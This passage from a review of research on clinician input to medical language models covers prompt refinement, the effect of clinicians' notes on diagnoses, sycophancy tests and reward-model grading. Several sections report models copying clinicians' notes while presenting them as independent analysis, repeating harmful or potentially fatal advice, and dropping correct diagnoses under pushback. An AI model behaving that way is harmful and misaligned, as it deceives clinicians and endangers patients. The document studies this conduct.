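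Vossler and colleagues offer a partial test of the expectation that experts matter more when the task is vague. They took the causes of long stays that their first prompt had found, before any clinician had reviewed an output, and sorted them into the 27 themes of the final analysis. Those causes covered 26 of the themes. By that measure, seven further rounds of revision added only one theme, delays in moving patients out of the emergency department.

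The researchers argue that the benefit of the clinicians' revisions lies in the detail of the findings and the ranking of themes. The first prompt's output attributed one patient's prolonged stay to adjusting a methadone dose. The final prompt's output showed that doctors had settled the dose a month earlier, but a failed handover to an outpatient clinic had forced them to start again, which added four days. The second explanation is far more useful to someone trying to fix the problem. The ranking of themes also changed, with a correlation of only 0.57 between the first and final lists, and local problems such as limited weekend services moved up. But the first prompt ran on GPT-5 Mini and the last on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, and the two analyses covered largely different patients. The study can't separate the clinicians' contribution from the effect of a better model.

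The brain injury score is the best evidence for the value of expert feedback. An optimiser would have kept the question about brain bleeds because it raised the AUC. Correcting the data lowered the measured AUC from 0.92 to 0.88, so a program set to maximise the AUC would not have made the change. The correction required someone who knew when during an emergency visit a doctor learns about a bleed.

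Even this comparison has gaps. None of the baselines let the agent run further rounds without human feedback. Feng and colleagues used OpenEvidence, an AI tool that searches the medical literature, instead of a clinician to represent an expert who lists risk factors once and gives no further feedback. Data scientists also made some of the important corrections, including the proposal to check the direction of the weights. The researchers have since turned the problems they found into a checklist for other teams. A second model given that checklist might catch some of the same errors, but the study doesn't test this.

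The evidence favours experts for deciding what to ask and for noticing when a good score measures the wrong thing. There is only weak evidence that they improve a prompt's wording more than an optimiser would. That comparison barely applies to the social work tool, because an optimiser had nothing to score until people had defined the task.

### One hospital and one model at a time

Three of the four systems come from overlapping teams at UCSF, so they do not independently confirm one another. The two tools for reading charts were built around a single hospital, and their prompts name its services and describe its problems. All four studies tested their systems on past records, and no patient's care depended on the results. The hospital projects used small samples of expert judgement, covering 85 notes for the social work tool and fewer than 100 hospital stays for the two analyses of patient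 flow.

Each prompt also suits the model its team refined it on. The social work tool used GPT-4o and StructEase used GPT-4o mini, and newer models have long since surpassed both. A hospital that moves to a newer model can't assume that old corrections still help, since some may guard against mistakes the new model doesn't make. Vossler and colleagues changed models twice during their revisions, based on the reviewers' judgement and without a direct comparison. They also ran the final system only once on each patient, with a setting that lets answers vary, so they don't know how much its list of causes would change on a second run.

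Some of the work seems to carry over between tasks. The readmission study started from the finished prompt for long stays and needed six versions, compared with eight in the first study, with few changes to how people checked the results. Both studies took place at the same hospital with the same data scientist and many of the same reviewers, so a hospital where staff take notes differently would be a harder test.

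## Clinicians' own reasoning as input: 61 diagnostic cases

The San Francisco teams reviewed experts' comments over several rounds before building them into a prompt. A doctor who tells a chatbot "I think this is lupus" also adds to its prompt, but nobody checks the addition first, and it applies only to one patient in one conversation.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez et al., 2026) measured how notes containing a clinician's reasoning affect a model's diagnoses and recommended next steps. Good notes greatly improved the answers, while bad notes made many models' answers worse than if the clinician had written nothing.

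### Three versions of each case

The New England Journal of Medicine publishes Case Records, accounts of difficult real cases in which specialists reason toward a diagnosis. The researchers collected 78 from January 2024 to January 2026 and rejected 17, mostly because the diagnosis depended on facts that appeared later in the article. They shortened the other 61 to end before the specialists' discussion, leaving the patient's history, examination and test results.

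Each model worked on each case without notes, with expert notes, and with misleading notes. The expert notes, taken from the published discussion, listed the diagnoses the specialists had considered, including the right one, and the tests and consultations that led to it. The misleading notes left out the right diagnosis and replaced those tests and consultations with steps that an inexperienced doctor who had missed it might suggest. A medical student drafted 259 of these steps and a clinician checked them. The harm they could cause ranged from wasted time to the patient's death.

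The prompt asked for three to seven diagnoses in order of likelihood and a list of next steps, and told the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician. The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba in 21 configurations, which differed in the model and in how much reasoning it could write out before answering. Each configuration answered each of the 61 cases 20 times per condition, for a total of 1,220 answers per condition. An LLM judge then compared the answers with the notes and the correct diagnosis. Its F1 score against human labels was at least 0.97 on every task.

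### How much of the gain is copying?

All 21 configurations listed the correct diagnosis more often with expert notes, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. The table shows how often seven of them listed it in each condition.

| Model | Alone | With expert notes | With misleading notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5% | 87.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.5% | 89.8% | 67.3% |
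| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.3% | 94.5% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 75.5% | 95.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 82.5% | 96.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 78.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% |

The expert's list already included the correct diagnosis, so a model could have scored well by copying the list into its own. Models appear to have done some of this. The share of answers with at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share with at least three of the clinician's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The models presented these items as independent analysis, so a doctor could easily mistake them for a second opinion even though much of the analysis repeated the doctor's own input.

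Models also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often, again in all 21 configurations. Copying explains this less easily because the model had to pick the right item from the list, though picking from a handful of candidates is much easier than picking from all possible diagnoses. Lopez and colleagues say they can't separate better reasoning from copying. Testing notes that included the expert's next steps but not the diagnosis would have helped separate the two. The misleading notes can't do this because they changed the diagnoses and the next steps together.

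### What misleading notes did

Misleading notes lowered the share of answers with the correct diagnosis by 5.4 points on average. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, more than half of its correct answers, while Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning showed no drop. The notes omitted the correct diagnosis but never argued against it, and this omission was enough for GPT-4o to leave it out too.

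Llama and GPT-4o gained the most from good notes and lost the most from bad ones. Gemini 3 Pro gained only nine points from the expert's notes. This pattern suggests that much of both the benefit and the harm comes from the models' tendency to reuse whatever the clinician wrote.

The researchers also tested GPT-4o on notes that real clinicians had written about six other cases. Of 92 sets of notes, 25 lacked both the right diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. These notes had no effect in three cases, where GPT-4o always listed the right diagnosis. Its success rate fell from 100% to 77.5% in a fourth case, and from 90% to 2.2% (four of 180 runs) in a fifth. The largest drop comes from one case and an old model, but practising doctors did make the mistakes in those notes.

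Some models may have seen the published cases in training, which could protect them from misleading notes. Lopez and colleagues write that no model did significantly better on cases published before its training data ended, but their supplementary table shows an exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the older cases, it scored 74.8% alone and 75.8% with misleading notes. On the newer ones, the notes lowered its score from 66.0% to 58.5%. Each group has only about 30 cases, but a hospital's patients are always new cases, so the average loss of 5.4 points may underestimate the loss in practice.

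### Repeating harmful advice

Clinicians graded the misleading next steps on a World Health Organization scale of harm. Two of them graded the same 114 steps and agreed on 78%, with a kappa of 0.72, which is high by the standards of this field. The clinicians judged 13 of the 259 steps harmless, leaving 246. The counts in the second column of this table were inferred from the published percentages, and the rates are averages over all 21 configurations.

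| Worst likely outcome | Number of steps | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild harm | 59 | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate harm | 99 | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe harm | 61 | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 27 | 32.1% | 5.3% |

On average, models repeated the most dangerous steps less often, but the rates differed widely between models. GPT-4o repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps in more than half of its runs, and Llama repeated 33.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated only 3.7%, or one step out of 27. But Sonnet regularly repeated 24.2% of the steps that could cause moderate harm, so even a fairly strong model could pass on a good deal of advice that would injure a patient without killing them.

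### When the clinician argues back

A second set of experiments looked at disagreement after the model had answered. The researchers took runs in which the model's list included the correct diagnosis and asked the model to choose one diagnosis from the list. If it chose wrongly, a simulated clinician argued for the correct diagnosis. If it chose correctly, the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Ideally, the model would change its answer often when it was wrong and seldom when it was right.

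| Model | Changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one | Changed the right diagnosis to a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3 80B Instruct | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3 80B Thinking | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o and Llama accepted almost any argument. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 and Qwen3 resisted bad arguments, but also most good ones. It's hard to tell whether reasoning made GPT-5 a better judge of arguments or just harder to persuade. With reasoning, the gap between the rates at which it accepted good and bad arguments shrank from about 41 points to about 20, but the ratio between them grew. A model that reasons more may also get the easier cases right at the start, leaving its errors on harder ones.

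In 20 of the 21 model configurations, a plausible wrong diagnosis changed more answers than an implausible one. GPT-4o still accepted 78.5% of the diagnoses that no expert would have put on the list. Giving reasons had less predictable effects. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the clinician explained the alternative and 16.5% of the time when the clinician only asserted it. Sonnet 4.5 gave up a correct diagnosis less often with reasons (42.9%) than without (73.9%). The researchers suggest that Sonnet may examine an explicit argument more critically, but they did not test this.

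Other evidence also weighs against relying on reasoning as a safeguard. In *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026) found that the written reasoning of "thinking" models often justified a user's wrong suggestion when the user spoke with authority. In the study by Lopez and colleagues, more reasoning generally protected GPT-5 against misleading notes. The effect was less consistent for the Claude models, which were more vulnerable with a very small reasoning allowance than with no reasoning.

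### Keeping only what the model repeats

Models often recommended a harmful step in some runs but not others, so a hospital could filter out many of these steps by running the model 20 times on the same case and notes and keeping only the recommendations that appear in more than half of the answers. With this filter, potentially fatal steps fall from 32.1% to 5.3%, and severely harmful ones from 41.0% to 9.7%. The method resembles the voting that improved Flan-PaLM's exam answers. Unlike rejection sampling with a trained grader, it doesn't require judging whether an answer is good.

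The improvement is smaller than it looks for a doctor who would otherwise run the model once. A step that appears in three of 20 runs counts in full towards the 32.1%, but a single run would show it only 15% of the time. The fairer comparison is with the average rate in one run, which must be lower than 32.1%.

The filter also removes good advice. Of 214 helpful steps in the expert notes, models repeated 73.1% often enough for the filter to keep them. The filter discarded another 20.5%, and the rest never appeared in the models' output. For the Gemini models, which copied least, the filter kept only 51% to 55% of the helpful steps. Twenty runs also cost about 20 times as much as one.

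The larger problem is that voting can't remove an error the model makes every time. GPT-4o and Llama, the models that most needed a filter, kept about 30% of the potentially fatal steps after filtering. They also kept more than 93% of the helpful steps, because they repeated nearly everything.

### Telling the model that the clinician may be wrong

The other safeguard costs almost nothing to run. In one version, the researchers placed a sentence before the clinician's notes saying that the clinician was not confident in them. In a second, the instructions to the model described the user as an inexperienced clinician prone to mistakes. A third version used both. They tested all three versions on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

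For GPT-5 and Gemini, each version recovered the correct diagnoses that misleading notes had pushed off the list. With the sentence about uncertainty, Sonnet did slightly better than it had alone (73.0% versus 70.5%). Expert notes still improved the diagnoses. Averaged over the three models and three versions, the effect on harmful next steps was large for the milder categories but not for the worst.

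| Worst likely outcome | In any run, before | In any run, after | In most runs, before | In most runs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild harm | 53.1% | 20.7% | 23.2% | 2.8% |
| Moderate harm | 53.5% | 19.0% | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Severe harm | 31.1% | 23.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| Death | 29.6% | 23.5% | 3.7% | 2.9% |

GPT-5 accounts for much of the weak result in the last row. Before the change, it repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps at least once. Afterwards, it repeated between 37.0% and 51.9%, depending on the version. The wording also did little to help GPT-5 or Gemini rank the right diagnosis first.

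Lopez and colleagues recommend that software ask doctors to flag their doubts and pass these on to the model. This would miss mistakes that doctors are confident about, which are probably more dangerous. A hospital could instead add the sentence to every set of notes, since it did not reduce the diagnostic benefit of expert notes. However, the experiment did not measure whether the models also stopped repeating helpful next steps. A model that treats all advice as doubtful might well drop some of them.

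### A trial with real clinicians

The clinicians were simulated, except in the test on 92 sets of notes, where no clinician was present. The notes were short and well organised, and nobody saw the model's answer and decided what to do with it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues had real doctors do this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). The two studies are not fully independent because Lopez and Everett worked on both.

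The trial included 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine and 39 of them still in training. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customised with a long prompt and no fine-tuning. The model gave its own analysis, then compared it with the doctor's in a table, pointing out disagreements and criticising each diagnosis. The doctor could discuss the case with the model before submitting a final answer. Drafted patient messages usually work the other way round, with the clinician correcting what the model writes.

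Doctors were randomly assigned to two groups. In the first, 27 doctors saw the model's analysis before forming their own. In the second, 43 doctors wrote their own answers, then pasted them into the model with the case. The answers they wrote before using the model served as the baseline. Two physicians graded every answer without knowing its source, using a 19-point scale that covered the list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

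| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary reference sources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then used the model | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the model's analysis first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Both ways of working clearly beat the baseline. An earlier trial with the same cases had found no significant benefit from an ordinary chatbot, so Everett and colleagues credit the customised prompt. The doctors in the earlier trial also had less experience with such tools (32% had never used one, compared with 8% in this one), which may explain part of the difference. The model working alone scored 90% according to the abstract, close to its median of 89.5%, and adding a doctor did not improve on either figure.

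Using the model also made some answers worse. Among the doctors who had answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

### Who should reason first?

The overall score did not differ significantly between the two orders. The gap was 3.0 points in favour of seeing the model's analysis first (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers planned the trial to detect a gap of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9% higher (P = 0.026). That was one of several secondary comparisons, and the researchers describe the whole trial as exploratory.

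The order had a much clearer effect on the model. The prompt told it to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's answers, but in the answer-first group it received those answers along with the case. In a sample of 29 cases from that group, the list from the model's own analysis contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. In 29 matched cases where it had not seen a doctor's answers, the figure was 3%. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

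Telling a model to ignore the doctor's answers doesn't stop those answers from affecting the output, because they are still in the prompt. The reliable way to get an independent analysis is to run the model on the case alone and save the result before anyone adds notes. Lopez and colleagues recommend this order for models that readily conform. For models that seldom change their answers, they suggest that doctors treat the output as a separate second opinion and not try to change it.

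Even if the model runs first, the doctor need not read its answer first. A doctor who does may rely on it, just as the doctor's notes can influence the model. The evidence on this is mixed. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study, cites earlier research in which suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but made little difference to those who had. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared doctors who diagnosed first with doctors who worked alongside an AI agent from the start. Accuracy improved by similar amounts, but the doctors who had diagnosed first ended up agreeing more closely with the agent, so writing down a diagnosis beforehand evidently did not stop them from moving towards the agent's diagnosis.

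A hospital could avoid both kinds of influence by having the doctor and the model work separately and compare their answers afterwards. The trial was meant to work this way, but its software put the doctor's answers in the same prompt as the model's task.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the 61-case experiment on the models of late 2026. The closest studies test sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. That is a slightly different problem, because a doctor can see a model change its answer to agree with them but may not notice when it reuses their notes.

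In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), simulated patients insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any new facts. When the wrong diagnosis was close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. The average for the study's nine models was 32.1%. Under this pressure, Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of these conversations, usually to something the patient had not suggested. Medical fine-tuning helped one model, MedGemma, which changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations, compared with 79.2% for the general model that shares its base.

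Some newer models still occasionally give way to pressure from clinicians. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) included false claims attributed to a doctor named in the patient's record. In a test on only ten records, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 resisted most of the pressure but sometimes gave way. Differences between developers also appear in more than one study. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* compared ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic under escalating objections and found Google's Gemini models the most resistant, consistent with their results on misleading notes.

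Studies disagree about whose mistakes mislead models most. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) gave three small open models the same wrong hint from people at four stages of medical training. Accuracy fell most when the hint came from a board-certified physician and least when it came from a first-year student. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* (2026) found the reverse in five much stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. These models gave up a correct treatment recommendation in 7.1% of responses overall, but in 19.3% when the objection came from a medical student.

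That last result complicates the advice to describe the clinician as inexperienced. The description made GPT-5, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash less likely to copy notes they received before answering. But if newer models yield more readily when a student objects to their answer, it could also make them less reliable later in the conversation. A hospital would need to test the wording in both situations.

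## Specialists train a grader: answers on gastrointestinal bleeding

A grader trained on specialists' marks could in principle reject an error that a model makes every time, which voting cannot do. Giuffrè, You and colleagues (2025), in *Expert of Experts Verification and Alignment (EVAL) Framework for Large Language Models*, built such a grader for questions about upper gastrointestinal bleeding, an emergency that kills up to 11% of patients. Detailed guidelines exist, but doctors follow individual recommendations at rates ranging from 14% to 96%.

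EVAL has two parts. One ranks whole systems by how closely their answers resemble those of leading specialists. The other trains a reward model on doctors' grades and uses it to pick the best of several answers to a question.

### Five guideline authors and 27 configurations

The "expert-of-experts" were Loren Laine, Alan Barkun, Guadalupe Garcia-Tsao, Ian Gralnek and Joseph Sung. All five are senior authors of bleeding guidelines in North America, Europe or the Asia-Pacific region, and co-authors of the study. They helped write 13 questions, nine about recommendations (such as the haemoglobin level at which to transfuse) and four about patient cases. Each expert then answered all 13 independently, producing 65 reference answers. Some were very short. Asked which risk score identifies patients who can safely go home, one expert wrote, "Glasgow-Blatchford Score. Most recommend score 0-1 as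 threshold".

The researchers tested nine models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview from OpenAI, Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and Mistral 7B. They ran each model both zero-shot and with retrieval from six guidelines, for a total of 18 configurations. They also fine-tuned seven of the models with LoRA on the text of the US guidelines, using none of the experts' answers, and ran two of the fine-tuned versions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with retrieval.

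Each of the 27 configurations answered each question ten times, producing 3,510 answers. Two gastroenterologists graded them without knowing which system had written them, and a third settled the 6.6% on which they disagreed. An answer passed only if it was accurate throughout, addressed the question and covered every critical point. The researchers also used 40 multiple-choice questions from the American College of Gastroenterology and 117 questions that 82 trainee doctors had asked a chatbot during simulated emergencies.

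### Ranking systems by similarity

Once the experts have written reference answers, a program can rank the systems without further help from the experts. It measures how closely each system's answers resemble the reference answers and averages the results. Giuffrè and colleagues compared three measures of resemblance.

The oldest, TF-IDF, compares words. It gives each word in a text a weight:

weight = (times the word appears) × (1 + log((1 + N) / (1 + n)))

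N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word, so rare words count for more. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights, which is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no words in common. Suppose an expert writes a sentence of ten different words recommending transfusion below 7 g/dL, and a model changes only the 7 to a 9. If all the words have equal weight, the similarity is 0.9, although the advice is wrong. A correct ten-word paraphrase that shares three words with the original scores 0.3.

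Sentence Transformers converts each text into a single list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. ColBERT makes a separate list for each token and matches each token with its closest counterpart in the other text, so specific clinical terms have more influence. The researchers trained ColBERT further on sets of three texts: an expert's answer, a guideline paragraph on the same point and a paragraph on a different point. This training made the answer's numbers more similar to the matching paragraph's and less similar to the other paragraph's.

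The table gives the Spearman correlation between each similarity ranking and the ranking by accuracy. The correlation is 1 when the two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Measure | 13 expert questions | 40 multiple-choice questions | 117 trainee questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ColBERT | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Sentence Transformers | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| TF-IDF | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

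ColBERT's results in the last two columns are the most convincing. Its scores came only from answers to the 13 expert questions, yet they predicted accuracy on questions the five experts had not written. The other two measures ranked Claude 3 Opus without guidelines highest, although graders passed only 73.1% of its answers, compared with 88.5% for the best system.

On the expert questions, ColBERT and the graders ranked the same 11 configurations highest. Within that group, however, the two rankings have a correlation of only about 0.1, calculated from the published scores. GPT-4o with retrieval, for example, was second in the graders' ranking and eleventh in ColBERT's. Some of that mismatch is probably chance, since the strong systems differ less from one another. But a hospital would be choosing among strong systems, so it would still need doctors to read the answers.

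### A reward model trained on marks

To estimate whether an individual answer is right, which a doctor can't learn from a ranking of systems, the team trained a reward model on pass or fail marks rather than on choices between answers. They adapted OPT-350M, a small Meta model with 350 million weights, to output g, the probability that an answer is correct. Training lowers −log g for answers the graders passed and −log(1 − g) for answers they failed.

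To get plenty of wrong answers, the researchers varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At a temperature of 2, an 80–20 split between two tokens becomes 67–33. Over a whole answer, these shifts usually produce errors or nonsense.

Four medical experts graded answers to the 13 questions, which the models generated at 11 temperatures from 0 to 2. A majority vote settled disagreements. The team trained the reward model on 7,150 answers from older configurations and tested it on 1,430 answers from GPT-4 with retrieval and 1,430 from the fine-tuned GPT-4o. If all four experts graded every answer, they gave about 40,000 grades.

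The reward model agreed with the graders on 87.9% of GPT-4's answers and 81.8% of GPT-4o's. These averages include answers generated at temperatures above 1.6, which were almost all wrong and easy for the reward model to classify. At temperatures below 1.2, it agreed with the graders on 90.0% of GPT-4's answers but only about 74% of GPT-4o's. The graders passed 88.0% and 89.3% of those answers, respectively, so passing every answer would have matched their grades almost as often as the reward model did for GPT-4 and much more often for GPT-4o.

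The reward model could still be useful as a strict filter. At temperatures below 1.2, it rejected 89.3% of GPT-4o's wrong answers, but also 27.4% of the right ones. By those figures, a hospital that withheld every rejected answer would lose about a third of all answers, but would lower the error rate from 10.7% of all answers to about 1.7% of those it kept.

Giuffrè and colleagues call the GPT-4o test external validation, but it used the same 13 questions and only the model was new. The trainees' questions are a harder test. Giuffrè's doctoral thesis, *Validation of Guideline-Aligned Large Language Models for Safe Clinical Decision Making* (2025), reports that the reward model's agreement with human graders on these questions ranged from 26.5% to 88.9% across the 27 configurations. In 17 of them, giving every answer the more common verdict would have matched the human graders more often than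 the reward model did. The lowest agreement was for a fine-tuned Llama 2 model that answered 26.5% of the questions correctly, so passing every answer would have produced the same score. The reward model seems to have learned much more about the 13 questions than about recognising sound answers in general.

### How choosing among several answers helps

In EVAL's version of rejection sampling, the model writes five answers and the doctor sees only the one with the highest score. EVAL does not fine-tune the model on the selected answers.

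Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a grader correctly judges 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. The doctor sees a random answer from those the grader passes, or from all the answers if none pass. An answer is right and passes with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and is wrong and passes with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. So 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), or 85.7%, of the answers that pass are right.

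| Answers generated | Right answer shown, 80% accurate grader | Right answer shown, perfect grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 74.4% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 85.7% | Over 99.9% |

With the imperfect grader, generating more than five answers adds almost nothing.

This calculation assumes that each new answer has the same independent chance of being right, but some questions are easy for a real model and others are impossible. Suppose that, out of ten questions, a model always gets five right, always gets three wrong and gets the other two right half the time. It still scores 60% on average, but selection can help only with the last two questions. Choosing from five answers with the 80% grader raises the score to 65.6%, and a perfect grader would raise it to only 69.4%.

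If the grader is wrong in a consistent way, selecting the answer it scores highest can make errors more common. Suppose a model gives a wrong transfusion threshold in 20% of its answers and the grader always scores that mistake above the right threshold. The highest-scored of five answers is then wrong whenever at least one of them contains the mistake, which happens 67% of the time. With ten answers, it happens 89% of the time.

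This can happen, for example, when a grader gives longer answers higher scores. *ConRub-Med* (2026) compared two scoring schemes for training a medical model. Training without a penalty for incorrect content produced higher rewards but a lower average on medical tests (49.3 versus 51.5), probably because longer answers received more credit. The EVAL team reduced this risk by limiting answers to the length of the longest expert answer.

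### What rejection sampling achieved

| Temperature | GPT-4 with retrieval, one answer | GPT-4 with retrieval, best of five | Fine-tuned GPT-4o, one answer | Fine-tuned GPT-4o, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2 | 88.0% | 89.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | 51.0% | 54.9% | 65.0% | 79.6% |
| Above 1.6 | 12.1% | 24.0% | 4.3% | 9.3% |
| All | 51.1% | 55.9% | 52.9% | 59.8% |

At ordinary temperatures, the gain was one percentage point. The study's abstract reports an overall improvement of 8.36%, which is a relative change, but the table's figures for GPT-4o imply 13%. The large gains came at temperatures that a hospital has little reason to use. Giuffrè and colleagues suggest that higher temperatures might help with complex cases, but the best of five answers at those settings was less accurate than a single answer at an ordinary temperature.

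The small gain is consistent with a model getting some questions wrong every time. Below 1.2, if errors were independent, selection should have reached about 98% given the reward model's accuracy on GPT-4o's answers, but it reached 90.3%. Most of the remaining errors were probably on questions where all five answers were wrong or where the reward model kept accepting the same mistake. With only 13 questions, a model that always misses one can score no higher than 92.3%.

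### A grader, retrieval or fine-tuning?

Giving the models the guidelines helped much more than the grader did, at least for the stronger models.

| Share of answers graded correct | Model alone | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, expert questions | 63.1% | 84.6% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4, trainee questions | 70.1% | 80.3% | 82.9% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o, expert questions | 69.2% | 87.7% | 88.5% | 83.1% |
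| GPT-4o, trainee questions | 71.8% | 82.1% | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, expert questions | 26.9% | 61.5% | 20.8% | Not tested |
| Llama 2 7B, trainee questions | 33.3% | 38.5% | 23.9% | Not tested |

For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, retrieval and fine-tuning each added 10 to 22 points. Neither needed new expert answers, although staff had to turn the guidelines' tables and figures into text and divide them into sections. The grader needed thousands of marks and added one point. The comparison is slightly unfair because the grader worked on systems that retrieval or fine-tuning had already improved. The study doesn't show what fine-tuning on the experts' own answers would have achieved.

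Retrieval looks like the safer method to try first, since fine-tuning made the smallest Llama model worse. A hepatitis C experiment in Giuffrè's thesis also favours retrieval. Four people who helped write the European guidelines graded GPT-4 Turbo's answers to 15 questions. They judged 36.6% of the answers fully accurate when the model worked alone, 71.7% after fine-tuning on guideline material, and 91.7% when the model received the ten most relevant guideline paragraphs. A hospital with little specialist time would probably do better to use it for preparing guidelines and checking a sample of answers than for training a grader.

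### One condition and a few authorities

Upper gastrointestinal bleeding suits this method because the guidelines are detailed and largely agree across regions. Giuffrè and colleagues say they can't claim that the reward model would work on entirely different clinical questions, and the trainee results suggest it performs poorly even on new questions about the same condition. Explicit scoring criteria would record more information than a pass or fail mark.

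The five experts had helped write the guidelines, the questions and the reference answers, and the graders judged accuracy against those guidelines and answers. "Accurate" in this study therefore mostly means "consistent with the guidelines", and a sensible answer for a patient the guidelines don't fit could be marked inaccurate. The results also depend on who does the grading. In the hepatitis C experiment, the guideline authors and four hepatologists at a referral centre graded the same answers. For the system that retrieved a single paragraph, the guideline authors passed 81.7% and the four hepatologists passed 60%.

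Much stronger models have replaced all those in the study, and nobody seems to have tested EVAL's reward model on them or on another disease. The University of Trieste's repository lists only six Scopus citations for Giuffrè and colleagues. A later test in the thesis covered liver disease more broadly, but it used multiple-choice questions, so it needed no grader. GPT-4o with both retrieval and fine-tuning scored 87.6% on that test, better than with either alone, whereas combining them had not helped on bleeding. Rajabnia, Davoodi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in the Clinical Management of Patients*, tested GPT-5 and four other models on the records of 384 patients with upper gastrointestinal bleeding. The models had to predict risk and endoscopy findings, and two gastroenterologists assessed quality themselves.

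Newer systems still use similarity to a reference, usually alongside other measures. The reward used to train *RSIMed* (2026), a medical model, gives similarity a weight of 5% and a graded score of the answer's quality a weight of 25%. *SDR* (2026) uses similarity to choose among several machine-written radiology reports, including some by GPT-5 mini, and reports substantial gains over choosing at random. But those gains are the best among many combinations of settings, so a hospital that had to pick one in advance should expect smaller gains.

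A general-purpose LLM judge would remove the need to train a grader, but EVAL did not include one for comparison. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Oral Health Consultations*, Shen, Zhang and Liu found that their AI judge gave inconsistent scores and differed systematically from human experts. They concluded that it was unsuitable for deciding whether clinical answers were safe.

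## Clinicians' votes and ratings: the MOOVE platform and Lausanne's hospital model

EVAL's reward model was trained on marks for only 13 questions and did badly on questions it had not seen. One remedy is to collect judgements on thousands of cases from many more clinicians. MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation) is a platform for doing this, and clinicians from more than 28 countries have used it. The LiGHT laboratory at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, uses the results to train and test its Meditron family of medical language models.

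On MOOVE, a clinician reads a case or question with two answers and chooses the better one, without knowing which models wrote them. The clinician also rates both answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. The choices can serve as preference data, and researchers can use the ratings to check whether clinicians tend to choose answers they rated as safe.

### A hospital adapts its own model

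Lausanne University Hospital (CHUV) used MOOVE to adapt a medical model with 70 billion weights. According to CHUV, 241 clinicians from 22 specialties wrote more than 3,700 vignettes and completed more than 12,500 evaluations. The hospital reports that the resulting model, Llama-3.1 Meditron-3-CHUV, improved significantly on its base version across 11 dimensions, including safety, fairness and clarity, and performed about as well as leading proprietary systems.

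Outsiders can't yet judge those claims, because the full paper does not appear to be out. Carra's slides about the project, *Keeping humans in the loop*, list the paper as under review and give slightly lower counts (231 experts and 3,394 vignettes). The hospital's summary omits the training method, the design of the test and the size of any gain. CHUV calls its data a preference dataset, so DPO or a reward model seems likely, but the team could also have fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers alone.

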